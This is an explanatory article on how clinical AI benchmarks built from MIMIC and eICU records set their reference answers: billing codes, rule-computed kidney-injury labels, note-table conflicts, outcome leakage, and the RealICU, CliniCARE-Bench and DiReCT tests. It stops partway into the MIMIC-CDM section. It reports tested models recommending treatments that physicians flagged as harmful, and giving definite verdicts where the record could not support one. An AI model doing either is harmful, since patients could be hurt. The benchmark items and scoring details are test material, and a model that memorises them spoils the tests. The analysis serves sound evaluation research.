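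### Active problems in eICU

Unlike billing codes, entries in eICU's list of active problems are timestamped. Pollard and colleagues found that 86% of patients have at least one entry from their first 24 hours. The other 14% were ill enough for an ICU, so they must have had a problem that nobody entered in the list during that time.

The time shows when staff entered the problem, which may be long after it began. The Lab for Computational Physiology's *diagnosis* page also warns that the table doesn't show which problems staff later resolved or ruled out, and that the entries may differ from the hospital's billing codes. These are five entries for one patient in the public extract from PhysioNet:

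| Minutes after ICU admission | Problem | Active on leaving the ICU |
|---|---|---|
| 685 | Change in mental status | No |
| 5,028 | Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) | No |
| 5,028 | High blood pressure | No |
| 5,035 | Low blood pressure | Yes |
| 5,035 | Schizophrenia | Yes |

The patient surely didn't develop schizophrenia three and a half days into an ICU stay. Staff probably learned of it then or hadn't had time to enter it earlier. It is also unclear whether they treated the clot, ruled it out or just tidied the list. If a test treats every entry as a confirmed diagnosis, "pulmonary embolism" will be the right answer in all three cases.

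Most diagnosis entries in eICU also have an ICD code, but vague ones may not. For example, "Diabetes mellitus" with no type has no code because the dataset's makers couldn't tell which one to use. A program that searches eICU by ICD code will miss these patients, even though staff recorded their diabetes.

### Labels computed by rule

A rule that uses only measurements avoids both the coder's judgement and the doctor's wording. Acute kidney injury is a common example. KDIGO, an international group that writes guidelines on kidney disease, defines it by changes in creatinine and urine. Let *C* be the current creatinine, *L* the lowest value in the previous 48 hours and *B* the baseline, meaning the patient's usual level before the illness. The patient has acute kidney injury if any of these is true:

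- *C* − *L* ≥ 0.3 mg/dL
- *C* / *B* ≥ 1.5, and the rise happened, or probably happened, within seven days
- urine output stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours

The ratio *C* / *B* also gives the severity. Stage 1 starts at 1.5, stage 2 at 2.0 and stage 3 at 3.0. A rise of 0.3 alone counts as stage 1. (There are further criteria for the higher stages, such as dialysis.)

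The baseline is often unknown, because few people have a blood test just before they fall ill. The invented woman's creatinine was 1.1 at 08:00, 1.6 at 12:00 and 2.3 at 20:00. A researcher could use the first ICU value of 1.1 as the baseline, or the 0.8 from her admission three years earlier. Some researchers use the lowest value of the whole stay, say 0.7 on the day she went home.

| Baseline | Ratio at 12:00 | Stage at 12:00 | Ratio at 20:00 | Stage at 20:00 |
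|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (first ICU value) | 1.45 | 1 | 2.09 | 2 |
| 0.8 (earlier admission) | 2.00 | 2 | 2.88 | 2 |
| 0.7 (lowest of the stay) | 2.29 | 2 | 3.29 | 3 |

If the test question is whether she reaches stage 2 by noon, the reference answer is "no" with the first baseline and "yes" with the other two. If the cutoff is midnight, the answer is "yes" with all three. Using the lowest value of the stay as the baseline also relies on hindsight, since nobody could have known on day 1 that her creatinine would fall to 0.7.

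The 48-hour limit can also change the label. When the woman arrived, her creatinine was 0.3 higher than three years before. A program that ignored the time limit would label her as already having kidney injury at 08:00. Under the full rule she didn't, because the rise didn't happen within 48 hours and 1.1 is only 1.38 times 0.8. If her creatinine had instead risen by 0.1 a day, from 1.1 to 1.4 over three days, a program using a 48-hour window would detect a rise of only 0.2 and no injury. With a 72-hour window, it would detect a rise of 0.3 and label her as having kidney injury.

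The urine rule depends on careful charting. If the woman weighs 70 kg, her limit is 35 mL an hour. A program that treats an hour with no entry as an hour with no urine can wrongly diagnose kidney injury when a nurse was too busy to record the output. Researchers often leave out the urine rule, and then they miss patients whose urine output falls before their creatinine rises.

Sepsis labels are harder to compute. The usual rule requires a culture and an antibiotic close together in time, as a sign that doctors suspected an infection, plus a rise of at least two points in an organ-failure score. eICU has almost no culture results, so researchers have to replace part of the rule, and the patients they label as having sepsis may differ from those in MIMIC.

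Some researchers treat a laboratory rule as the truth and score the billing codes against it. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* did this for kidney injury and six other conditions, using records from Stanford and a children's hospital in Toronto. The approach is sound for low blood sodium, which is defined by a laboratory result, but its accuracy for kidney injury is limited by the chosen baseline.

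Computed labels are consistent and anyone can reproduce them, which is an advantage over billing codes. But they test only a small part of diagnosis. A model that correctly predicts the woman's creatinine gets a perfect score even if it can't identify whether infection, dehydration or a drug damaged her kidneys.

### When notes and tables disagree

The reference answer can also depend on whether the test builder takes it from the notes or the tables. *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in MIMIC-III. Annotators read 105 notes and picked out 4,101 statements they could look up, such as "WBC 10.0" (a white cell count) or "Vancomycin was started". They searched 13 tables for each one and marked the statement as inconsistent if the value, the date or any other detail differed. They didn't assume that either source was correct, since both can contain errors.

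In Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, the same research group extended the work to statements that need interpretation, such as a trend over several days. This second dataset, EHR-ReasonCon, also uses 105 notes. The share of inconsistent statements was similar in both:

| Type of note | EHRCon | EHR-ReasonCon |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 727 of 1,908 (38%) | 1,456 of 3,497 (42%) |
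| Physician note | 300 of 1,530 (20%) | 453 of 2,841 (16%) |
| Nursing note | 141 of 663 (21%) | 286 of 1,704 (17%) |
| All | 1,168 of 4,101 (28%) | 2,195 of 8,042 (27%) |

Many of these disagreements would not matter to a patient. In EHRCon, 56% of them concerned time. In 58% of those, or about a third of all the inconsistencies, the note and the table were exactly one hour apart, possibly because of a software fault. An hour's difference would not change the answer to a test question about the highest white cell count of the stay, but it might change the answer to one about the count at 12:00.

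Discharge summaries were about twice as likely to disagree with the tables as notes written during the stay. Kwon and colleagues suggest that doctors make more mistakes when they summarise a whole admission at the end. This matters for MIMIC-IV, where discharge summaries are the only notes by the treating doctors. Researchers can't repeat the check on times in MIMIC-IV, because its makers removed the dates from the notes instead of shifting them.

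Schwethelm and colleagues did compare other facts in MIMIC-IV. The discharge summary and the tables agreed on the patient's sex in 99.96% of admissions and on the hospital service at discharge in 99.16%. They agreed much less on the drugs patients took at home. Only about 74% of the drugs in the summaries were also in the emergency department's list for the same admission, even after the researchers matched brand names to ingredients. Either list could be incomplete, so a question about a patient's home medication can have two defensible answers.

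### What a missing measurement can reveal

The absence of a test result can help a program predict what happens to a patient. Doctors usually order a lactate test because something about the patient worries them, so a missing lactate result suggests that they were not worried. Statisticians call this informative missingness. Suppose doctors measured lactate in 40 of 100 patients, and 10 of those 40 died, compared with 2 of the other 60. A program given only the list of who was tested, without the results, would predict death with an AUROC of about 0.75.

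The eICU study of organ failure scores described earlier shows a similar pattern, with patients who had all six measurements dying almost twice as often as eICU patients overall. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (Khaled, Sabir and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison on MIMIC-IV in which one type of neural network matched the best program when it also received markers for missing values. The account is brief and second-hand, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

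A missing test can also mean that the patient is dying. When care changes to keeping a dying patient comfortable, staff stop drawing blood, so the gap in the record predicts death rather than recovery.

Language models can also pick up clues from which tests doctors ordered. If a prompt lists only those tests, three troponin results within six hours suggest that someone suspected a heart attack, even if all three are normal. The model may then name heart disease because the doctors were looking for it. Researchers could check for this by deleting all the results, leaving only the names and times of the tests, and seeing how much of the model's score remains. Filling in average values for tests the doctors didn't order would hide the clue, but it would also give the model measurements that the doctors never had.

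### Codes that give away the outcome

Billing codes cause leakage when researchers include them in a model's input. Ramadan and colleagues tested how much the codes reveal about an admission's outcome. They trained three standard models to predict in-hospital death from billing codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory values or drugs. Their data covered 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, of which 2.0% ended in death.

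The AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used much more of the record. The codes most strongly linked to death included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care (treatment that aims at comfort), but a doctor who already knows that a patient is brain-dead doesn't need a prediction. One of the programs also relied on a code for a scratch on the eye. Ramadan and colleagues think this code may be a sign of survival because staff may record such small injuries mainly when a patient is stable.

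In a review of 100 of the most cited prediction studies on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, 92 predicted something about the current admission. Of those 92, 37 (40.2%) used billing codes from that same admission as inputs, which the documentation of both datasets warns against.

The 40% applies to heavily cited studies, which may not be typical, and the review didn't measure how much the codes improved each study's results. Some codes do little harm. For example, doctors usually know about a patient's diabetes when she arrives, so a code for it reveals little about what happened later. Using only codes from earlier admissions is safer, but many patients have none.

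Removing the codes doesn't remove every leak. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) left the codes out of a model that predicts death from the first 48 hours in the ICU. In a second check, the researchers found that an earlier version of their model had also received the total length of the ICU stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. They removed it and replaced all their earlier results.

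Correct time stamps aren't always enough either. The preprint *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of predicting death at the moment when staff disconnect a ventilator. The family may already have agreed to end treatment, so the model may be detecting that decision even though it uses only data available at the time.

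### Extracting diagnoses from the summaries

Researchers can avoid billing codes by taking diagnoses from the doctors' notes. People who do this by hand usually cover only a few hundred notes. For MIMIC-Note-Extract, Schwethelm and colleagues used fixed rules for simple sections of the discharge summaries and Google's Gemini models for complicated ones. The model fees totaled €1,895.

The three doctors who checked samples of the output scored both the single items and the whole cases, where one wrong item makes the case wrong:

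| Section of the summary | Items correct | Whole cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge diagnosis | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Medications on admission | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| Pertinent results | 92.2% | 89.5% |
| Discharge medications | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| Physical examination | 95.2% | 80.7% |
| Past medical history | 95.2% | 72.8% |

The figures for whole cases are more relevant to a test that gives a model a patient's complete history, since more than a quarter of the histories contain at least one error. Most errors were omissions or wrong details, such as a single dose recorded as a daily one. Invented items were rare (14 of 13,744 judgements). The figures for drugs are less reliable than they appear, because the researchers excluded items that the doctors considered ambiguous, which made up 24% of the judgements on discharge medications and 19% of those on admission medications.

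The extracted lists averaged 3.30 doctor-written diagnoses per admission, while coders billed for an average of 12.38. Only 45% of the doctors' diagnoses resembled the title of a billing code from the same admission. Many of the mismatches were differences in wording, or a single phrase from the doctor that corresponded to several codes, so the mismatch rate is not an error rate.

The extracted lists keep the doctor's wording, so "possible pneumonia" should remain "possible". They also separate the main diagnosis from the others where the doctor did. This makes them a better source than billing codes for testing whether an AI can identify what was wrong with the patient. But the doctors who checked the output measured only whether it matched the summary, so a wrong diagnosis copied from the summary would still count as correct.

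The extracted diagnoses are still hindsight labels, because they come from summaries written by someone who had seen the patient's whole course. Like those summaries, they don't record when the invented woman's doctors first suspected septic shock or what else they were considering at noon on the first day.

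## Recorded treatment decisions and expert review

Test builders can also take reference answers from what the doctors did. In the invented woman's MIMIC-IV record, a nurse gave her an antibiotic at 09:40 and started a drug to raise her blood pressure at 10:00. A test builder could hide those rows, ask a model what to do next, and count the antibiotic as the right answer.

The rows recording an antibiotic order don't show why the doctor chose that drug. The doctor may have suspected pneumonia, wanted to cover several infections at once, or used the ward's standard order. The rows also don't show whether the choice was right. Even if the patient recovered, another drug might have worked faster, and nobody can repeat the admission to find out. A test that scores models on agreement with the recorded choice would therefore penalize a model for suggesting a better drug and reward it for repeating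 a doctor's mistake.

Three tests based on MIMIC-IV use expert input to deal with this. For RealICU, senior physicians judged the recorded treatment. For CliniCARE-Bench, clinicians wrote rules for what a record can and can't establish. For DiReCT, physicians wrote out the reasoning from a patient's findings to the diagnosis.

### How physicians judged the treatment in RealICU

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RealICU*, selected 94 ICU stays by 94 patients, balanced between those who survived and those who died. They cut each stay into half-hour windows and picked about ten windows per stay, 930 in all. At least two of five senior ICU physicians labelled each window after seeing the patient's whole course. The model sees only what came before, plus the current window with the staff's actions removed. The labels cover four tasks:

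- **Patient status:** whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating.
- **Acute problems:** what needs active treatment now.
- **Recommended actions:** what would help within the next hour.
- **Red flags:** what a reasonable clinician might do that would harm this patient. These labels serve to check the model's recommendations.

The physicians also rated 2,196 actions that staff had recorded in these windows. They judged 72.45% best practice, 22.36% acceptable and 5.19% potentially harmful. At least one potentially harmful action appeared in 93 of the 930 windows.

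Shen and colleagues conclude that a test shouldn't treat recorded actions as the right answers. But their list of right answers consists of the best-practice and acceptable actions plus any that the physicians added. About 95% of the recorded actions therefore stayed in, and a model that imitated the staff would still do well. In one published case, the staff recorded only a drink of water and the patient's weight over half an hour, and the reference answer was to give water and track the weight. The tested system suggested cutting back a diuretic, adjusting a blood pressure drug and checking potassium, and got no credit for any of these suggestions.

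### What the models scored

The study tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B, each with four ways of handling the record. In the first three, the model received all the earlier data, only the current window, or a few windows that a search program picked as relevant. The fourth, the researchers' own ICU-Evo system, keeps running notes on trends, critical events and hypotheses about the patient. For problems and actions, the table gives the share of the physicians' items that the model's top five suggestions covered.

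| Model | Input | Status correct | Problems covered | Actions covered | Harmful recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All earlier data | 29.8% | 30.8% | 15.2% | 13.7% |
| | Current window | 31.5% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 15.1% |
| | Retrieved windows | 40.2% | 34.2% | 31.3% | 21.6% |
| | ICU-Evo | 45.9% | 52.6% | 53.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | All earlier data | 29.4% | 34.8% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
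| | Current window | 23.3% | 29.3% | 28.1% | 16.5% |
| | Retrieved windows | 28.8% | 34.9% | 39.8% | 23.4% |
| | ICU-Evo | 31.2% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | All earlier data | 22.5% | 22.6% | 22.2% | 11.7% |
| | Current window | 15.2% | 12.6% | 24.2% | 8.0% |
| | Retrieved windows | 31.5% | 21.1% | 32.4% | 9.5% |
| | ICU-Evo | 25.3% | 36.2% | 35.7% | 11.7% |

All three models are older than today's best, and the project page by Shen and colleagues has no results for later ones.

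The status scores look very poor. The physicians labelled 63% of the windows "stable", so a program that always answered "stable" would beat every system in the table. On the study's other measure, the average F1 across the three statuses, that program would get about 0.26, compared with 0.365 for Gemini with ICU-Evo and 0.264 for GPT-5.4.

The prompts probably explain some of the low scores. They allow the answer "insufficient data", but that isn't the reference answer for any of the 930 windows. RealICU therefore always marks it wrong, even when the model is given half an hour of sparse data on which a physician might well have abstained.

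### The harmful-recommendation rate

For each stay, let *n* be the number of actions the model recommended and *h* the number that matched a red flag. With *S* stays, the rate is:

harmful-recommendation rate = (1/*S*) × Σ (*h* / *n*)

The overall rate of harmful recommendations is the average of the stays' individual rates, so each stay counts equally, however long it lasted. Suppose a model makes 10 recommendations in one stay, 1 of them harmful, and 40 in another, 20 of them harmful. The stays have rates of 10% and 50%, so the overall rate is 30%, even though 21 of the 50 recommendations (42%) are harmful.

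The study's best-known result is a trade-off between useful and harmful advice. When GPT-5.4 used ICU-Evo instead of retrieved windows, it covered more of the right actions (53.4%, up from 39.8%), but its rate of harmful advice about doubled, from 23.4% to 47.3%. Shen and colleagues think that models recognise part of a syndrome and then propose the whole standard treatment without checking for reasons against it. In one case, a woman had bleeding around the brain and high pressure in her skull, and ICU-Evo recommended mannitol or concentrated salt solution, both standard treatments. Her sodium was already dangerously high, and the physicians had ruled out both except as a last resort.

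The explanation is plausible, but the 47.3% is inconsistent with the paper's breakdown by disease. In that breakdown, GPT-5.4 with ICU-Evo has a harmful rate between 10.4% and 18.2% in each of the five largest groups, which make up 82% of the stays. For the overall rate to reach 47.3%, the other stays would need an impossible average rate of about 197%. Gemini's 30.0% fails the same check.

The paper also reports 394 harmful recommendations by GPT-5.4 with ICU-Evo. If the system made four or five recommendations per window, as in the two published cases, those 394 would be 8% to 11% of its recommendations. The paper lists the same share of actions covered, 53.4%, for Gemini and GPT-5.4, but Gemini covered only 30% to 38% in each of the five disease groups, so a number may have been copied into the wrong row.

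Shen and colleagues also ran the systems on a larger set of windows labelled by a language model. GPT-5.4 had a harmful rate of 9.0% with ICU-Evo and 9.6% with retrieved windows, and it covered fewer of the right actions with ICU-Evo (36.8% compared with 43.5%). Qwen's harmful rate rose from 22.5% to 29.2% with ICU-Evo, but it didn't cover more of the right actions either. The models clearly made some dangerous recommendations, but the evidence that better coverage increases harm is much weaker.

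### Problems with the physicians' labels

All of RealICU's labels were made in hindsight. Suppose the invented woman's doctor orders a CT scan with contrast dye at noon to rule out a perforated bowel. A reviewer who knows that she had pneumonia, and that her creatinine later reached 2.3, may call the scan potentially harmful because the dye can strain the kidneys. But the order was sensible at noon, because an undetected perforation could have killed her.

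The study's written instructions for the language model that labelled the larger set are unclear about how to treat such a case. They tell it to consider "the eventual outcome known to you" but also to avoid judging by "impossible foresight".

Hindsight also complicates the comparison the researchers consider most informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always agreed with the physicians about patient status when it saw the whole stay (F1 of 0.987), but its F1 was only 0.365 when it used ICU-Evo in real time. They conclude that the model has the medical knowledge but fails to combine evidence over time. Some of that gap must come from seeing data from later in the stay. Measuring how much would require giving physicians only the data up to each window and checking how often they matched the hindsight labels.

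In 80% of the chosen windows, at least half of the entries were actions by staff. This gives the physicians plenty to rate, but the 5.19% applies to busy periods in an unusually sick group of patients. It also leaves few windows for testing whether a model can recognise that nothing needs doing.

When the physicians disagreed about a label, the researchers dropped it. This removed only 9 of 930 status labels, but 162 of 1,220 red flags (13%). So if one physician thought a drug was dangerous and another didn't, a model was not penalized for recommending it. These disputed cases are also the ones in which it would be most useful for a model to express doubt.

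Finally, a program checks whether a model's free-text answer matches the physicians' answer. It converts each phrase into a list of numbers and counts two phrases as a match if their similarity is at least 0.5. An intensive-care specialist had labelled 100 pairs of phrases, half of them true matches. At this threshold the program found 92% of the true matches and made no false ones. But with only 50 non-matching pairs tested, the false-match rate could be as high as about 6%, which isn't far below the 9% harmful rate on the larger set.

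Phrases can also be similar because they concern the same subject, even if they give different advice. One patient had a heart defect that kept blood oxygen between 85% and 93%, and the red flag was giving oxygen to raise it above 95%. ICU-Evo recommended continuing a low flow of oxygen, aiming for 88% to 92% and avoiding excess. The program counted this as harmful, though it was nearly the opposite of what the red flag warned against. The physicians might still have objected, since they wanted oxygen given only if the level fell below 85% or the patient had symptoms.

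### Four verdicts in CliniCARE-Bench

CliniCARE-Bench, which Scale AI published in August 2026, tests whether an agent can audit a past case, not whether it can choose a treatment. For example, the agent might investigate whether staff treated sepsis on schedule, or whether a discharge list left out one of the patient's regular drugs. Chatrath and colleagues had clinicians develop 25 such scenarios and applied each to 30 patients, for 750 cases in total.

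The agent can look up one patient's records, run calculations and read a collection of clinical guidelines, and the test environment logs every step. The agent must then choose one of four verdicts: "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous". "Lack of data" means the record is missing something the question depends on, and "medically ambiguous" means the evidence is there but doesn't support a single interpretation. Unlike RealICU, the test has cases where abstaining is the right answer.

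In one scenario, the agent must decide whether an ICU patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer is "yes" if any creatinine value in that period reaches one of the KDIGO thresholds (0.3 mg/dL above the baseline, or 1.5 times the baseline). The baseline is the lowest creatinine from 3 to 12 months before admission. If there is none, it is the value at admission or, if that is also missing, an estimate for patients with known chronic kidney disease.

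Suppose the invented woman has her scan at 13:00 on day 1. Her previous admission was three years ago, which is too old, so her baseline is the 1.1 from her arrival. A result of 1.4 or more after the scan means "yes". The table shows her actual result and some alternatives:

| Creatinine in the 48 hours after the scan | Other facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 at 20:00 | None | Yes |
| 1.2 at 20:00 and 1.2 the next morning | None | No |
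| 1.2 at 20:00 only | None | Lack of data |
| No result | None | Lack of data |
| 2.3 at 20:00 | She is on long-term dialysis | Medically ambiguous |

A single creatinine result of 2.3 is enough for "yes", because no later result can undo the rise. If the only result is 1.2, the verdict is "lack of data", because her creatinine could have peaked the next day, when nobody measured it. The verdict is the same if the record shows when a doctor ordered the scan but not when it took place, because nobody can tell which results came after it. The usual thresholds don't apply to a patient on dialysis, whose creatinine depends largely on the machine.

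The rules are sensible, but the systems aren't given all of them. Their question explains how to choose the baseline and mentions the kidney guideline, but it doesn't say that a "no" requires two results. A system that answers "no" after finding one normal result therefore loses the point.

Another problem with the first row of the table is that the woman's kidney injury began before the scan. Her creatinine had already reached 1.6 at noon, an hour earlier. The rule still makes the verdict "yes", although a careful reader could say that she didn't "develop" the injury after the scan. On average, the 16 systems got 76.7% of the cases in this scenario right, ranging from 60% to 93%.

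### How well the systems knew when to abstain

These are the results for all 750 cases. The third column counts a correct verdict only if the agent reached it without a prohibited shortcut.

| System | Correct | Correct without a shortcut | Gave a definite answer when it should have abstained | Abstained when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
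| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 31.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9% | 59.1% | 38.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.9% | 60.0% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% | 65.6% | 36.7% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.7% | 58.3% | 52.0% | 7.8% |
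| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 60.8% | 39.3% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% | 56.1% | 52.7% | 12.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 14.0% |

The benchmark page by Chatrath and colleagues has no results for later models.

The published percentages imply that abstaining is correct in 150 of the 750 cases, 123 for lack of data and 27 for medical ambiguity. A system that never abstained could score up to 80%, so overall accuracy is a weak measure of how well a system abstains.

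Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too rarely, because each wrongly answered at a higher rate than it wrongly abstained. But the two rates have different denominators. Claude Opus 5 gave a definite answer in 48 of the 150 cases where it should have abstained, and abstained in 63 of the 600 where it should have answered. It therefore abstained 165 times in total, more than the 150 abstentions in the reference verdicts, and six other systems also abstained more often than the reference. These systems mainly struggle to recognise which cases can't be decided from the record, and a general instruction to be more cautious might just produce more needless abstentions.

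Asking again doesn't help much either. When five systems each judged a smaller set of 148 cases three times, they gave the same wrong verdict every time in 13.5% to 20.9% of the cases, depending on the system. Claude Opus 4.8 was also no more accurate when the researchers let it use 72% more text to work through each case.

### Right answers by the wrong route

For each scenario, clinicians listed what a sound investigation must do and must not do. Prohibited shortcuts include relying on a billing code alone, treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure, and claiming a cause that the record doesn't support. GPT-5.5, a language model, checks the agent's report and step log for any prohibited shortcuts. Defect-free accuracy counts a verdict only if it is correct and the agent took no such shortcuts.

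Defect-free accuracy is 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower than ordinary accuracy, and the models' ranking changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the largest drop, from 72.7% to 57.9%, so about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly below Claude Sonnet 5 on ordinary accuracy but slightly above it on defect-free accuracy.

GPT-5.5's score falls the least, and GPT-5.5 is also the judge. To check for bias, the researchers had a panel of five models grade the same investigations. The panel members disagreed on 16% of the criteria but gave similar scores overall. Strong bias is therefore unlikely, though a small difference between two systems could still depend on the choice of judge.

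In one case, a patient with cirrhosis came in confused and with fluid in the abdomen. An infection of the fluid was a leading possible trigger for the confusion, but nobody had taken a sample, so the correct answer was that there was not enough data to tell. Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a definite answer, and seven of those said there was no infection.

Only GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out that staff should have investigated further, but it answered "no". The three systems that correctly answered that data were lacking (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus) met none of the criteria for a sound investigation. They may have reached the right verdict by luck, and a test that scored only the verdict would have ranked them above GPT-5.6 Sol.

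### Reference answers written by language models

Physician review is expensive, so both studies also used language models to write reference answers. For RealICU, Gemini 3.1 Pro read each patient's whole course and labelled 11,862 windows. Its labels agreed closely with the physicians' on the original 930 windows, with F1 scores ranging from 0.895 for recommended actions to 0.987 for patient status and acute problems. But this comparison used only labels the physicians had agreed on, so it doesn't show how Gemini handles disputed cases.

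Gemini was also one of the models tested, but there is little sign that it benefited from labels that reflect its own habits. With ICU-Evo, Gemini led GPT-5.4 on patient status by 8 points under its own labels and by 15 points under the physicians'. GPT-5.4 led on acute problems by about 4 points under both sets of labels.

In CliniCARE-Bench, nearly all the reference verdicts come from models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each investigated every case with access to the full rules, and the majority verdict became the reference. The models were unanimous in 556 cases and split two to one in 183. In the other 11, they gave three different verdicts, and clinicians chose the reference verdict.

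Clinicians then checked 75 cases, 70 of which had a majority verdict. They agreed with 64 of these verdicts (91%), including all 46 unanimous ones but only 18 of the 24 split ones. If a quarter of all 183 split verdicts are wrong, as in this sample, the test has about 46 wrong verdicts (6% of its cases), while GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 5 is about four cases. In a separate check of 25 cases by two clinicians each, the clinicians agreed with each other on only 80%, so some of these questions may not have a single right answer.

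The check behind the 91% was also less independent than it appears, because the clinicians read the three models' reports and didn't search the record themselves. If all three models missed a sentence in a discharge summary, the clinician probably missed it too. The reference verdict would then be wrong, and a tested model would gain a point for missing the sentence and lose one for finding it. This favours models that make the same mistakes as the three voting models, which models from the same family are likely to do.

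Two of the three models that voted, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the systems tested, and Claude Opus 5 is the successor to the third. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 came first and second, which could be because they are good. Gemini came seventh, so having voted doesn't guarantee a high rank. To find out how many errors the three voting models share, clinicians would need to search the records of a sample of the unanimous cases.

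When the three models voted with the full rules, they chose the eventual reference verdict about 90% of the time on average, but when the rules were hidden during the test, GPT-5.5 matched it in 76.1% of cases and Gemini in 72.7%. Some of this gap is inevitable, because the models' own votes decided the verdict. But some of the errors counted as poor reasoning probably occurred because the system didn't know exactly what the test required.

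### Reasoning that physicians wrote out

*DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) provides physicians' accounts of how the evidence leads to a diagnosis, which RealICU and CliniCARE-Bench don't include. It covers 511 notes from MIMIC-IV and 25 groups of diseases. The researchers removed the diagnosis from each note and kept six sections, including the patient's history, the physical examination and the test results. Nine physicians marked the findings that support the diagnosis, 8.5 per note on average, and explained what each one shows. Three senior experts checked their work.

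The physicians followed flowcharts that the researchers had built from clinical guidelines. The stroke flowchart starts at "suspected stroke" and then branches into strokes caused by a blockage and strokes caused by bleeding. In one case of bleeding, GPT-4 Turbo took a temporary loss of vision as proof of a blockage, although that symptom supports only a suspected stroke. It treated the bleeding visible in the brain as a minor clue. Scoring only the final diagnosis would have caught the error but not shown where the reasoning went wrong.

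DiReCT scores the findings and the explanations separately. Suppose the physicians mark 8 findings and the model marks 10, and 6 are the same. There are 12 different findings in total, so the model gets 6/12, or 50%, for findings. If its explanation and the diagnosis it attaches match the physicians' for 4 of them, it gets 4/12, or 33%, for explanations. The best of the seven models from 2024 did much better on diagnoses than on explanations:

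| Model, with the full guideline charts | Diagnosis correct | Findings | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.1% | 37.1% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.2% | 25.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.3% | 23.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.4% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

A low score for explanations doesn't always mean bad reasoning. The physicians knew the diagnosis, worked from the finished discharge summary and attached each finding to one step of the chart, so a model that reasoned soundly in another order would lose points. Their explanations also don't record the reasoning of the doctors who treated the patient, who had to consider other diseases. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, decided whether a model's explanations matched the physicians', and its decisions agreed with those of three physicians about 84% of the time.

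In 73 of DiReCT's 511 notes, the record didn't contain enough evidence for the diagnosis, for example because a test was missing. Wang and colleagues had the physicians add an invented but plausible finding to each of these notes. With the full charts, GPT-4 Turbo got 26.0% of these diagnoses right from the original notes and 58.9% from the amended ones. In CliniCARE-Bench, the right answer for such a note might have been "lack of data", but DiReCT has no such answer, so these notes needed added evidence to support a definite diagnosis.

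Later studies have reused the notes, but few have published results for newer models that can be compared with the original results. *BRIDGE* (2025) includes the notes in a much larger set of tasks. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) uses 100 of them, chosen for their long explanations. *MultiDx* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 randomly selected notes. The model recovered 47.3% of the physicians' reasoning, but its first diagnosis was right in only 29.3% of cases. GPT-4 Turbo's figure was 61.1%, but the sample is small and the two studies set up the task differently, so the gap doesn't show that the newer model is worse at diagnosis.

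## Tests of step-by-step diagnosis

Unlike RealICU and DiReCT, a step-by-step test makes the model gather its own evidence. The model starts with the patient's story and has to request the examinations, blood tests and scans it wants before it names a disease. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, introduced MIMIC-CDM (for "clinical decision making"), a test of this kind that many later studies reuse. It covers 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain from one of four conditions:

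| Condition | What is inflamed | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | The appendix | 957 |
| Cholecystitis | The gallbladder | 648 |
| Pancreatitis | The pancreas | 538 |
| Diverticulitis | Small pouches in the wall of the large bowel | 257 |

### Choosing and cleaning the cases

Hager and colleagues searched the billing codes for the four conditions and then checked each discharge summary by hand. They kept a patient only if the doctor had listed one of the four as the first diagnosis, and they dropped anyone who had two of them. These checks make the labels more reliable than billing codes alone.

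They also had to remove the diagnosis from the evidence. The history of the illness and the physical examination come from the discharge summary. If the history named the disease, they dropped the patient, who had usually come from another hospital with the diagnosis already made. They kept only the "findings" section of each radiology report, because the radiologist's conclusion often names the disease, and replaced any other mention of the disease with three underscores. They also removed patients with no physical examination, laboratory results or imaging, according to the dataset's page (Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert, 2024, *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making*).

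The remaining cases are unusually clear because the test excludes patients whose pain nobody could explain and those whom a doctor diagnosed without a scan.

### Requests and scoring

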